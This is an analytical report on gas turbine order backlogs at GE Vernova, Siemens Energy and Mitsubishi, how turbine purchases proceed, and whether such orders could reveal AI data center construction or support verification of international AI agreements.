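# Gas turbine order backlogs as evidence of power plants built for AI data centers

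## Large gas turbines, the firms that make them, and how they are bought

A gas turbine is an engine that burns fuel, usually natural gas, in compressed air and uses the hot gas to turn a shaft. In a power plant, the shaft drives a generator. Three firms make most of the large ones: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany, and Mitsubishi Power, a brand of Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Since 2024, orders have filled these firms' production schedules years ahead. Part of the demand comes from AI data centers, where companies run clusters, large groups of linked AI chips that can work on one task.

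A buyer must pay a deposit on a large turbine years before it produces any power, so the makers' order books might show early who is building power plants for AI clusters, and on what scale. The reliability of this evidence depends a good deal on how turbines are sold, especially on how much the buyer has settled when the maker first counts the sale.

### Heavy-duty and aeroderivative turbines

A gas turbine has a compressor at the front, burners in the middle and the turbine itself at the back. The compressor squeezes incoming air to roughly twenty times atmospheric pressure. The burners then heat it, to around 1,600°C in the most advanced machines, and the hot gas expands through rows of turbine blades and spins them. More than half of the turbine's power drives the compressor, and the rest drives the generator. Hotter gas generally allows more of the fuel's energy to be converted into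 electricity, so much of the engineering effort goes into parts that can withstand the heat.

A heavy-duty gas turbine is a large stationary machine for power plants that typically produces about fifty to several hundred megawatts (MW). In simple cycle, the turbine runs alone and does not use the heat in its exhaust, which leaves at around 600°C. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to boil water and drive a steam turbine, which adds roughly half as much power again for no extra fuel. The 7HA.03, GE Vernova's largest model for North American grids, produces about 430 MW in simple cycle and about 640 MW in combined cycle. The smaller 7HA.02 produces about 384 MW and 573 MW, and Mitsubishi Power's M501JAC comes close to the 7HA.03 on both measures. These are catalog ratings for mild weather, and output falls on hot days. IEEFA's *Global gas turbine shortages add to LNG challenges* (2025) describes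 a plant on order in Vietnam, O Mon IV, which is to get 1.16 gigawatts (GW) from two Mitsubishi JAC turbines and their steam equipment, or 580 MW for each gas turbine.

GE Vernova leaves out the steam turbine when it reports gigawatts of gas equipment, to match the order data of the research firm McCoy Power Reports. Scott Strazik, the company's chief executive, explained the practice at an investor conference in March 2026. He described contracts for three Vietnamese plants of 1.6 GW each, which the company would usually count as about 1 GW of gas turbine each (GE Vernova, 2026). Anyone who reads the reported gigawatts as power plant capacity will therefore underestimate combined-cycle plants by a third or more.

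An aeroderivative turbine is a smaller, quickly installed turbine derived from a jet engine. GE Vernova makes its own by attaching aircraft engines to generators, and Strazik said they usually produce 30 to 60 MW. Aeroderivatives can adjust quickly to a changing load, but they turn less of their fuel into electricity than a large combined-cycle plant does. According to IEEFA, their traditional buyers are small industrial sites and peaking plants, which run only when demand is high. City utilities buy them too. The 100 MW station in Reuters' *GE Vernova to supply gas turbines for new Missouri power plant* belongs to Springfield's city utility.

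The two types overlap in size. GE Vernova also sells older heavy-duty designs of about 60 to 100 MW, and Strazik said in March that the company was selling these for data center projects and adding 2 GW of annual capacity to make them at its factory in France. Unit counts can also be misleading about capacity. GE Vernova's *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026) reports that the company took orders for 52 heavy-duty units and 61 aeroderivatives in the second quarter of 2026. But the HA class, the company's largest and most efficient, made up more than half of all the gigawatts it had under contract, counting both orders and reservations.

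Fuel efficiency explains much of the preference for large turbines. An advanced turbine converts roughly 43% of the energy in its gas into electricity in simple cycle and about 64% in combined cycle, so a combined-cycle plant burns about a third less gas for the same output. Strazik argued that customers plan to run the equipment near full output for 20 years, long enough for even a few points of efficiency to be worth a lot. However, Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, found that North American developers were favoring simple-cycle plants and combined-cycle plants with a single gas turbine because they can finish these sooner.

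### Why three firms dominate

Estimates of the three makers' combined share run from about two-thirds to about 90%, mostly because they measure different things. IEEFA puts it at roughly 90% of orders for turbines over 100 MW since 2015. According to BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, the three control about 66% of the world's manufacturing capacity for gas turbines of every type, and will have about 70% by 2030. That count includes 26 manufacturers and 44 assembly plants, many of which make only turbines much smaller than a 7HA. *Leading three manufacturers providing two-thirds of turbines for gas-fired power plants* (Martos, 2024) covers plants under construction in August 2024. The 90% figure is the relevant one for gigawatt-scale power plants, though it is an average over a decade and the share may be falling.

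Market shares within the group change from year to year. Mitsubishi had 36% of the world market by megawatts in 2023 and 56% of the advanced class, according to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Mitsubishi Power Achieves #1 Global Gas Turbine Market Share in 2023* (2024), which uses McCoy's data. A year later GE Vernova had retaken first place in the advanced class, according to the consultant Mark Axford in Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas Turbine Market Report*. In the separate market for aeroderivatives, GE Vernova and Baker Hughes, an oilfield equipment company, together had about 85% of 2024 sales. Both use engines from GE Aerospace.

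The hardest parts to make are the blades just behind the burners. Kaufman (2025), in *Why GE Vernova's stock is power surging after just one year*, describes single-crystal alloy blades with precisely punched holes, which let the machine run at temperatures that would normally melt metal. Ordinary metal solidifies as many small grains, and under heat and load it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Growing the whole blade as one crystal removes those boundaries. The holes let cooler air from the compressor flow out over the surface as a protective film. Few foundries can do this work, and turbine makers have to share them. BloombergNEF lists single-crystal blades, large forgings and specialty alloys among the current bottlenecks, and notes that aerospace and defense firms compete for some of the same parts.

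A new manufacturer that can make the blades must still show that the whole turbine works reliably. A new heavy-duty design needs thousands of hours of testing under working conditions, sometimes more than ten thousand, before it can enter commercial service, according to *燃气轮机第二梯队争抢AI电力缺口* (王 and 徐, 2026) in the Chinese business magazine *Caijing*. Established makers can point to their existing fleets instead. GE Vernova's HA turbines passed four million operating hours in the second quarter of 2026, nearly ten years after the first one entered service. A lender financing a billion-dollar plant has good reason to prefer a turbine with that record to one that has only been tested.

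Those fleets also bring in money long after the sale, because owners need parts, inspections and overhauls for decades and usually buy them from the original maker. Services made up about 45% of GE Vernova's revenue across all its businesses in 2025. The company also monitors customers' turbines remotely from a center in South Carolina. 王 and 徐 cite a Siemens Energy estimate that its current new-equipment business will lead to some €30 billion of service work over 20 years. A maker with few turbines in operation has neither this income nor the repair network, and the buyer of an unfamiliar turbine risks waiting for parts.

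A slump in the 2010s has also discouraged new firms from entering the market. Between 2011 and about 2020, according to 王 and 徐, annual world sales of turbines over 100 MW fell from 249 units to around 110, while the industry could in theory make nearly 400 a year. Makers sold some of their most advanced models at a loss. Siemens cut almost 9,000 jobs in its gas and power business between 2017 and 2019, and GE's power division cut more than 18,000. Expanding a heavy-duty line and its suppliers takes three to five years, so a firm that starts today depends on demand in 2030 or later. The three incumbents have mostly chosen to increase output from factories they already own.

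Among the smaller makers, Italy's Ansaldo Energia, South Korea's Doosan Enerbility, and China's Shanghai Electric and Dongfang Electric make heavy-duty turbines. Baker Hughes, Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines, Japan's Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Germany's MAN Energy concentrate on smaller units. 王 and 徐 credit Doosan with 13% of new orders in the first quarter of 2026, although one large contract can swing a quarterly share. Dongfang has its own 50 MW design but also builds the M701F4, a Mitsubishi design, and shipped one to Cambodia in August 2026. A count by factory would assign that turbine to Dongfang, while a count by design would assign it to Mitsubishi.

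### How a purchase proceeds

A purchase of a large turbine now usually begins with a slot reservation, a paid agreement that holds a future place on the maker's production line before the buyer signs a firm order. The most useful public account of the terms comes from Strazik, who said in a March 2026 appearance that customers have often put down 20% to 25% of the value of the gas turbine contract as a deposit. This figure applies only to GE Vernova.

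Individual deals show some of that variety. In February 2026 the Canadian electricity producer Maxim Power reserved a slot for one 7HA.02 and its generator. Root's *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* reports that Maxim owed a nonrefundable deposit during 2026 and was to negotiate the turbine's price with GE Vernova later. IEEFA cites a developer who paid GE Vernova a nonrefundable $25 million to hold a turbine for delivery in 2030.

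The $25 million looks low next to Strazik's percentage, because it would be 20% to 25% of a contract worth only $100 million to $125 million. Strazik put the full cost of a US combined-cycle plant at $2,500 to $3,000 per kilowatt, with GE Vernova's equipment at about a third of that. A plant with a single 7HA.02 would therefore need roughly $480 million to $570 million of GE Vernova equipment, and the deposit on all of it would be around $100 million or more. Perhaps the developer's payment covered only the gas turbine at an earlier price, or was a first installment. Either way, a deposit of this size is a heavy expense for a small power producer but a much lighter one for a hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta that runs very large data centers and spends tens of billions of dollars a year on them.

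After reserving a slot, the buyer works on securing a site, permits and a gas supply, which may require a new pipeline connection. The buyer also needs a contract with an engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) firm, which designs and builds the plant. Strazik said that customers with reservations often lack this contract and may be unsure about fuel, and that some data center customers have paid the deposit before choosing a site. A reservation is therefore good evidence that someone wants a turbine, but much weaker evidence of where a power plant will be built.

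The customer next places a firm order, a signed contract to buy specified turbines. Only then does GE Vernova add the turbines to its backlog, the total of firm orders it has not yet delivered. Strazik said in March that customers take 6 to 18 months to go from reservation to order. He said the interval was perhaps growing because customers had begun to reserve slots as late as 2031 and were still working through their construction contracts and fuel supply. For example, Oglethorpe Power, a cooperative in Georgia, made a reservation for one project in the fourth quarter of 2024, and the order was expected to be booked in 2025, according to the notes to GE Vernova's announcement.

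GE Vernova reports the two stages separately. At the end of June 2026, it had 53 GW of orders and 63 GW of reservations, and it calls the 116 GW total its gigawatts under contract. Press reports often call that total a backlog. For example, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) lists it as a backlog alongside 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi.

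The buyer then waits for the turbine to be built. A customer asking in March 2026 could not get a new heavy-duty turbine from GE Vernova before 2029. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Mitsubishi Power executive Javier Cavada described delivery times of five years and order books filled through 2030. Customers make down payments, which GE Vernova said in July were funding its plan to raise output from 20 GW to 30 GW a year by 2030.

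After a turbine is delivered, workers must install and test it before it can operate regularly, a process called commissioning. They can start only once the foundations, gas line and electrical connections are ready. They align the turbine with its generator, fire it for the first time, connect it to the grid or the site's own network, and test it at increasing output. In a combined-cycle plant, they also have to finish the boiler and steam turbine. Strazik's rule of thumb was that a heavy-duty turbine arrives in about three years but cannot enter service for about five, and that a unit shipped in 2029 would start up in 2031.

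The queue had lengthened by July, when GE Vernova expected that by the end of the year it would have sold most of its production through 2030 and more than half of its slots for 2031. If the two-year gap between shipment and operation holds, a customer who takes a 2031 slot will have a working plant around 2033. Some buyers will take longer or drop out.

### Dedicated generation, grid supply and bridging power

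A turbine can supply a data center under several arrangements, which leave quite different evidence. Dedicated generation means a power plant whose main purpose is to supply one data center or campus, whether or not the plant also connects to the grid. Many such plants are "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so their power reaches the data center without crossing the public grid.

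Developers choose dedicated plants largely to save time. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line in an advanced economy usually takes four to eight years. 王 and 徐 report that a growing number of US data centers are building gas plants on or near their campuses to avoid that wait, and Luckow gives the same reason for the behind-the-meter plants in North America.

When a data center gets its power from the grid, a utility or an independent power producer buys the turbine and sells the electricity to whoever is connected. A new data center may be the reason the utility needs more capacity, but no particular turbine is assigned to it. For example, Oglethorpe Power supplies 38 local cooperatives that serve about 4.7 million Georgians, and an order in its name looks the same whether the new demand comes from homes, factories or a data center.

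Bridging power is temporary on-site generation that a data center uses until its grid connection or permanent plant is ready. Small turbines and piston engines are suitable because customers can get them sooner. Strazik said GE Vernova often saw them used alongside its own deals. In these cases, the customer starts on small machines, switches to heavy-duty turbines when those enter service, and keeps the small ones as backup in place of the usual diesel generators. A campus that follows this plan buys two sets of generating equipment for the same chips, so adding up both orders overstates how much computing it will house.

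### From megawatts to chips

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip behind many of the large AI systems of 2023 and 2024, needs about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to the other parts of the server, the network and the cooling. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, one 7HA.03 could supply about 330,000 H100s in simple cycle and about 490,000 with its steam turbine.

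Those figures apply only if the turbine never stops. Turbines need regular maintenance and sometimes shut down without warning, so a campus that relies on its own plant has to install more capacity than it uses. If a campus has three turbines and any two must be able to carry its full load, each turbine supports a load equal to only two-thirds of its rated output. A grid connection or a bank of batteries could reduce the need for spares, and a plant with many small units can keep a smaller fraction of its capacity in reserve.

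Newer chips also use more power. A rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. With cooling and other overhead, 2 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable estimate. Later generations need even more. The table applies these assumptions to a 7HA.03.

| Output per gas turbine | H100s, no spare | H100s, one turbine in three spare | Chips at 2 kW, one turbine in three spare |
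| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple cycle, 430 MW | 330,000 | 220,000 | 140,000 |
| Combined cycle, 640 MW | 490,000 | 330,000 | 210,000 |

Each newer chip does far more work than an H100, so the lower chip counts in the last column do not mean less computing. By the table's arithmetic, a 45 MW aeroderivative turbine could run about 35,000 H100s with no spare, and a campus would need nine or ten such turbines to match one 7HA.03 in simple cycle.

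The conversion also applies to the makers' totals, but the result depends on whether the buyer adds steam turbines. One gigawatt in GE Vernova's figures could supply about 770,000 H100s if the turbines run in simple cycle. If the buyer adds steam turbines and gets 1.6 GW, as in Strazik's Vietnamese example, the same reported gigawatt could supply about 1.2 million, before any allowance for spares.

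## What the three makers' order books show, 2024 to 2026

GE Vernova had 122 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of September 2026, almost double the 62 GW a year earlier. Order books at Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi are growing too, but the three firms count different things over different periods. GE Vernova's total includes reservations as well as firm orders, so it does not change when a buyer turns a reservation into a firm order.

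### GE Vernova's total since 2024

GE Vernova publishes the most detail of the three. The table gives its position at the end of each quarter, in gigawatts.

| End of | Firm orders | Reservations | Total | Signed in quarter | Shipped in quarter | Latest delivery year sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | – | – | 55 | – | – | – |
| September 2025 | 29 | 33 | 62 | – | – | – |
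| December 2025 | – | – | 83 | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 | – | – | 2031 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 | 20 | 3 | 2031 |
| September 2026 | – | – | 122 | 11 | 5 | 2032 |

The split for September 2025 comes from Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). The September 2026 figures come from GE Vernova's October earnings call, as reported in Ehsan's *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (2026).

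GE Vernova (2025) reported that the total grew from 55 to 62 GW during the third quarter of 2025. Some investors' accounts wrongly date the 62 GW total to the end of 2024, which makes the later growth look slower than it was. Later reports imply about 47 GW for the end of 2024, which fits the series well because it leaves a rise of 8 GW for the first half of 2025. If 47 GW is right, the total grew about 2.6-fold in 21 months.

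Most of that growth came between October 2025 and June 2026, and it was faster than GE Vernova expected. In October 2025, Strazik expected the total to approach 70 GW by December, according to Utility Dive, but it reached 83 GW. In July 2026 the company expected at least 125 GW by the end of the year, and by October it had raised that to at least 130 GW. To go from 122 GW to 130 GW while shipping another 5 GW, it would have to sign about 13 GW in the fourth quarter, a little more than in the third.

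Firm orders and reservations both grew between September 2025 and June 2026, firm orders by 24 GW and reservations by 30 GW. Reservations made up 53% of the total at the start of that period and 54% at the end.

Customers signed for 11 GW in the third quarter of 2026, down from 20 GW in the second. This could be the start of a slowdown, but one quarter is weak evidence. The three Vietnamese plants that Strazik described in March total about 3 GW, so the timing of a few contracts can make a quarter look strong or weak. GE Vernova also had fewer early delivery slots left to offer, and a buyer who needs power in 2029 has little use for a turbine that ships in 2032.

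### How orders, reservations and shipments change the total

The total rises when a customer signs for new equipment and falls when the company ships a turbine. For the third quarter of 2026, the calculation is:

116 GW at the end of June + 11 GW signed − 5 GW shipped = 122 GW at the end of September

This calculation does not show conversions, in which a customer with a reservation signs a firm order for the same turbine. If customers had converted 10 GW of reservations on July 1, firm orders would have risen from 53 to 63 GW and reservations would have fallen from 63 to 53 GW. The total would have stayed at 116 GW, even though those customers would have made a much stronger commitment. GE Vernova said in July that it expected many conversions in the second half of 2026, enough for firm orders to overtake reservations. Starting from the June balances, that would require a little over 5 GW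 of conversions and no new demand for turbines.

In the second quarter, the backlog of firm orders grew by 9 GW even though 3 GW shipped, so customers must have placed about 12 GW of firm orders. Some of these were converted reservations. Reservations still grew by 7 GW, so customers must have made more than 7 GW of new ones. The balances would be the same if customers had converted 5 GW and reserved another 12 GW, or converted 10 GW and reserved another 17 GW. The published totals therefore do not give the rate at which reservations turn into orders, which would be one of the most useful numbers for forecasting power plant construction.

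Cancellations are also hard to detect. A customer who gives up a slot lowers the total, so a large wave of cancellations should make the reported total lower than the calculated one. The two match in the third quarter. In the second quarter, 100 plus 20 minus 3 gives 117 GW, and GE Vernova reported 116 GW, a difference within rounding error. Each calculation uses four numbers rounded to the nearest gigawatt, so rounding could conceal almost 2 GW of cancellations, or about four 7HA.03 turbines. If the company subtracts cancellations before it reports the gigawatts signed, even more could go undetected.

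### How many years of work GE Vernova has

Dividing the 122 GW total by annual output gives the simplest estimate of how long it would take to build. GE Vernova said in July that it had reached a rate of 20 GW a year, which would mean 6.1 years of work. It shipped 5 GW in the third quarter, which matches that rate, but only 3 GW in the second, equivalent to 12 GW a year.

Six years is an overestimate, though, because the company plans to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The next table shows when it would ship the 122 GW under that plan, if shipments stay at 5 GW in the last quarter of 2026 and output in 2027 and 2029 falls halfway between the company's targets.

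| Period | Output (GW) | Left of the 122 GW at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October to December 2026 | 5 | 117 |
| 2027 | 22 | 95 |
| 2028 | 24 | 71 |
| 2029 | 27 | 44 |
| 2030 | 30 | 14 |
| 2031 | 30 | none by about midyear |

On these assumptions, the contracts last about 4.7 years. This agrees with the company's July forecast that more than half of its 2031 slots would be taken by the end of the year.

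Customers have bought some slots for delivery in 2032 even though, by the arithmetic, 2031 still has room. Some probably chose 2032 because their sites, permits or gas connections will not be ready sooner. The furthest delivery year, often quoted in headlines, is therefore a poor measure of the queue, because it depends only on the customer with the latest delivery date.

On the same assumptions, the 53 GW of firm orders in the backlog at the end of June would keep the factories busy only until late 2028. That fits with the 2029 date GE Vernova was giving new customers in March. Many of the slots for 2029 and later must therefore belong to customers who have only reservations. With about two years between shipment and operation, those slots correspond to plants that would open in 2031 or later. Forecasts for later years therefore rely more on buyers who have not yet signed a firm order. The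 division is only approximate, because some firm orders are for late delivery and some reservations are for early slots.

### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

Siemens Energy's fiscal year runs from October to September, so its third quarter of 2026 covers April to June. Its main figures are:

| Measure | Figure | Date or period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm orders | about 60 GW | end of March 2026 |
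| Firm orders | 69 GW | end of June 2026 |
| Reservations | 27 GW | reported in June 2026 |
| New firm orders | 15 GW | April to June 2026 |
| Shipments | 6 GW | April to June 2026 |
| Expected deliveries | 15 to 16 GW | fiscal 2026 |
| Furthest deliveries on offer | 2030 to 2031 | April 2026 |

The June backlog, orders, shipments and expected deliveries come from Penrod (2026), *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. They fit the 60 GW backlog that S&P Global reported for March, since adding 15 GW of orders and subtracting 6 GW of shipments gives 69 GW. The reservations figure is less certain because it comes from a republished news article, *Siemens Energy Faces Four-Year Turbine Delivery Delays Amid Record Order Backlog* (2026), although that article gives the same 60 GW of firm orders as S&P Global.

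Siemens Energy expected its combined orders and reservations to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September 2026. The total would already have been 96 GW in June if reservations had stayed at 27 GW.

Siemens Energy took 14 GW of turbine orders in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy’s gas turbine boom*. A year later, it took more than that in three months. Its 69 GW backlog would take about four and a half years to deliver at 15 to 16 GW a year, while GE Vernova's firm orders in June would take 2.7 years at 20 GW a year.

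Accounts of Siemens Energy's waiting time differ. S&P Global reported in the spring that the company was fully booked until fiscal 2028, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly. Jessica Jensen, a regional sales executive at the company, said in April that production was sold out and new orders were for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). Jensen spoke at a gas conference in Florida about large power equipment, so perhaps the later dates apply mainly to large turbines for the United States.

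In November, Siemens Energy reported a backlog of €164 billion at the end of fiscal 2026, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026). That is 19% more than the €138 billion it reported a year earlier. These sums cover the whole group, including grid equipment, wind turbines and decades of service work, so there is no reliable way to convert them into gigawatts of gas turbines.

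Mitsubishi gives less detail. Its fiscal year starts in April.

| Measure | Figure | Date reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backlog, large turbines only | 35 GW | August 2026 |
| Delivery time | about five years | July 2026 |
| Order books filled | through 2030 | July 2026 |
| Planned capacity | twice the fiscal 2024 level by fiscal 2030 | June 2026 |

Penrod (2026) reports the backlog figure in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*. As a rough estimate, if 35 GW of firm orders filled the factories from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, Mitsubishi would be making about 8 GW of large turbines a year. If reservations also fill some of those slots, it would be making more.

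### Why the three totals cannot be added

The figures that Jaffe listed for the three makers in August 2026 add up to 220 GW. That total includes 63 GW of reservations at GE Vernova, while the other two makers' figures are backlogs. Without the reservations, the total falls to 157 GW and Siemens Energy moves ahead of GE Vernova, with 69 GW of firm orders in June compared with 53 GW.

Because of this difference, converting a reservation into an order raises Siemens Energy's backlog but leaves GE Vernova's gigawatts under contract unchanged. In Siemens Energy's first fiscal quarter of 2026, customers converted 12 GW of reservations and made 12 GW of new ones, according to *Siemens Energy Posts Record Orders as AI Data Centers Fuel Profit Surge*, a machine-written summary from Particle.news. The conversions added 12 GW to the backlog before shipments were subtracted, and the reservation total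 did not change. GE Vernova's method would also have shown 12 GW of growth, but from the new reservations.

The makers also include different sizes of turbine in their order figures. Mitsubishi's 35 GW covers only large ones, while GE Vernova includes its aeroderivatives. GE Vernova's customers ordered 61 aeroderivatives of 30 to 60 MW each in the second quarter, a total of 1.8 to 3.7 GW, or roughly 15% to 30% of that quarter's firm orders. Siemens Energy appears to include many smaller machines as well. Particle.news counted 102 turbines in the quarter with 12 GW of conversions. If those conversions made up most of the orders, the average turbine was not much larger than 120 MW, far below the size of a 7HA.

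GE Vernova leaves out steam turbines, which could cause a larger error in comparing the makers. If another maker counted the full output of its combined-cycle plants, a plant would appear about one and a half times as large in its figures as in GE Vernova's.

The three makers also number their quarters differently. Jaffe described all three figures as results for the third quarter of 2026, but April to June was the third quarter only in Siemens Energy's fiscal year. It was GE Vernova's second quarter and Mitsubishi's first. Anyone who compared GE Vernova's actual third quarter with Siemens Energy's would be using figures three months apart, and in 2026 GE Vernova's total could change by 6 to 17 GW in that time.

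A better comparison uses new firm orders from the same months. From April to June, Siemens Energy took 15 GW and GE Vernova about 12 GW. wallstreetONLINE's *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026) reported a record 38 GW of new orders in three months, 71% more than a year earlier, with Siemens Energy in the lead. The article appeared in August, so the figure probably covers the same quarter for the whole industry. In that case, the two firms took about 70% of all orders, and Mitsubishi and the smaller makers shared the remaining 11 GW.

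At that pace the industry would take about 150 GW of orders in a year, more than most executives estimate. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, put the world market at 100 to 120 GW (Steitz, *Iran war adds to AI boom as demand for gas turbines rises*). Mitsubishi Power's Javier Cavada told S&P Global that annual demand had passed 100 GW, three times its level before the pandemic. The April to June quarter may have been unusually busy.

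### Rising prices

GE Vernova expects its 2026 gas equipment orders to be priced about 50% higher per kilowatt than its 2025 orders, Strazik said on the October call. The company had also reported that orders in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20% above those of the fourth quarter of 2025, and Ehsan gives a similar figure for the third quarter. The two comparisons are compatible if prices had already risen considerably during 2025. A 2026 order priced 50% above the 2025 average, but only 20% to 25% above late 2025, would mean that late-2025 orders were already 20% to 25% above that year's average.

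Part of the 50% increase reflects a change in what customers bought, rather than a higher price for the same turbine. GE Vernova said its second-quarter figure was higher partly because customers bought more aeroderivatives, which cost more per kilowatt than heavy-duty turbines. Customers who converted reservations also added combined-cycle equipment to their orders. A steam turbine adds to the price of an order but not to its reported gigawatts, so the price per reported kilowatt rises when more buyers choose combined cycle, even if equipment prices stay the same.

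The mix can lower the figure too. GE Vernova expects a lower price per kilowatt in the fourth quarter of 2026 because more of the conversions will be for 50-hertz turbines. A large turbine spins at a speed that matches the frequency of the grid, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 hertz in Europe and most of Asia, so the makers build separate models for each. A large 50-hertz turbine is almost certainly not meant for a data center in the United States, so a count of large turbines by frequency would rule out a good part of the order book for US data centers, even if the buyers are unknown.

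Order prices also lag behind the market. GE Vernova attributed part of the increase in the first half of 2026 to the conversion of higher-priced reservations, so customers agreed to some of the prices in those orders months earlier. The company will collect most of the money only when it ships the turbines, several years from now.

wallstreetONLINE went further and wrote that prices would triple by 2031. At 50% a year, a tripling would take less than three years. But prices are unlikely to keep rising that fast while all three makers are increasing production, unless demand grows faster still.

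### Plans to raise output

GE Vernova plans to expand within its existing factories, mostly by adding machinery and using its production lines more efficiently. Customers' deposits have made this easier to pay for. In the second quarter of 2026, changes in working capital brought in $6.4 billion, mainly from down payments on turbine orders and reservations and from orders for grid equipment. In October the company raised its free cash flow forecast for the year from about $12 billion to between $16 billion and $17 billion.

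Turbomachinery Magazine noted in August that Siemens Energy had not published its manufacturing capacity in the way GE Vernova has. Bruch said in June that the company would increase capacity steadily until 2030 but had reached the limit of what it could add in the short term. The 15 to 16 GW it expected to deliver in fiscal 2026 is probably the best available guide to its current output.

Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030, which exposes it to a fall in orders. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' chief executive, Eisaku Ito, argued in November that growth in electricity demand does not depend on data centers alone, and that the effect would be limited if some of the projected demand failed to appear, according to Penrod (2026), in *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*.

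Higher output shortens the queue even if nobody cancels. At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova's 122 GW would last until late 2032, more than a year later than under the expansion plan. A fall in waiting times over the next few years could mean that the factories are catching up, and would not by itself be evidence that AI companies had lost interest. If the volume of new contracts does not fall while waits shorten, the extra output explains the change.

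The plans also limit how many turbines can reach data centers this decade. On the assumptions used above, GE Vernova will make about 103 GW of gas turbines from 2027 through 2030 for all customers worldwide, and most of those production slots are already taken. An AI company that wants more of these turbines must take over another buyer's slot, wait for one to come free, or buy elsewhere.

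## Three views of what turbine orders can reveal

Order totals in gigawatts do not identify the customers, and there are three main views of what turbine orders can reveal about AI. The first is that suppliers' records are useful evidence of who is building large data centers. The second is that turbine orders reflect electricity demand of every kind and cannot identify AI builders. The third is that anyone who wants to find AI clusters should track chips.

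Nobody appears to have argued for supplier records or chip tracking with gas turbines in mind. Both views come from research on how countries could verify that others are keeping an agreement on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight verification proposals into categories, none of which covers purchases of power equipment. This section therefore reconstructs the case for turbine records from arguments about other equipment. The total-demand view needs less reconstruction because it follows closely from what turbine makers tell investors.

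### Supplier records as evidence

The idea of watching purchases comes from nuclear arms control. Intelligence agencies monitor trade in nuclear equipment because some purchases suggest that a country wants a weapon, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The agencies have shared intelligence with one another, intercepted shipments and relied on informants. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran also had to report many of its nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body.

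Baker applies these methods to AI in a sketch of how inspectors could find advanced chips at undeclared sites. They would monitor purchases of equipment used to build and run data centers, study satellite images, and inspect suspicious locations. Baker says the sketch is meant to show that methods with a historical record could work, and is not a policy suggestion.

Purchase records can undermine a cover story, as a case from Syria shows. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency had stopped the deliveries after an air strike destroyed a building that inspectors suspected was a reactor. The documents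 made Syria's explanation much harder to believe, though they did not prove that it was building a reactor.

A false explanation for a large turbine would have to fit even more records. A buyer who claimed that two 7HA turbines were for a factory would need a gas supply, a construction contract and an electricity load that matched this claim.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, come closest to proposing supplier records as a tool. They point out that data centers have many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal hidden data centers. But their scheme has six main layers, including security features in chips and whistleblower programs, and treats this as one of 15 supplementary methods. They class a method as supplementary if its scope is very limited or a determined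 country could clearly get around it.

They also argue that evading a weak detection method can expose a country to a stronger one. For example, a government might put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, but it would probably need help from one of the few companies that have built one, and someone there might talk. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly ranks surveillance of the few pressure-vessel makers and of the ships that lay power cables as the most effective way to detect an underwater project, and finds that detection becomes much harder once the data center is in place.

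Large turbines have some of the same features. The three dominant makers are all based in the United States or allied countries. Buyers pay large deposits five years or more before a plant starts up, so a sales record could exist long before satellites could photograph a building. Over those years, employees of the maker, the gas supplier and the construction firm all learn something about the project.

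The deposit deters bluffing better than it deters concealment. Few people would pay $100 million to pretend to be building a power plant. But a government or company that wanted to hide a real one could pay the deposit through an intermediary, and the order book would record the intermediary's name. The length of the project and the number of people involved are probably bigger obstacles to secrecy than the money.

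This view also depends on records beyond the published totals. A maker has each customer's contract and delivery schedule, and often operating data from the turbines. Governments could require makers to share these records under an agreement. Without such access, outsiders have to rely on announcements, permits and leaks, some of which commercial databases already track. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* reports that the firm is tracking more than $55 billion worth of projects featuring GE Vernova, including more than $15 billion in the United States and Canada. Some of those projects may use other GE Vernova equipment or have nothing to do with AI, but the figure suggests that outsiders can trace many purchases.

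Customs records are another possible source. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest searching import and export data for unusual movements of key components for large AI facilities. This could reveal a turbine that Siemens Energy ships from Germany to Texas, but would miss one that GE Vernova builds in South Carolina for an American customer.

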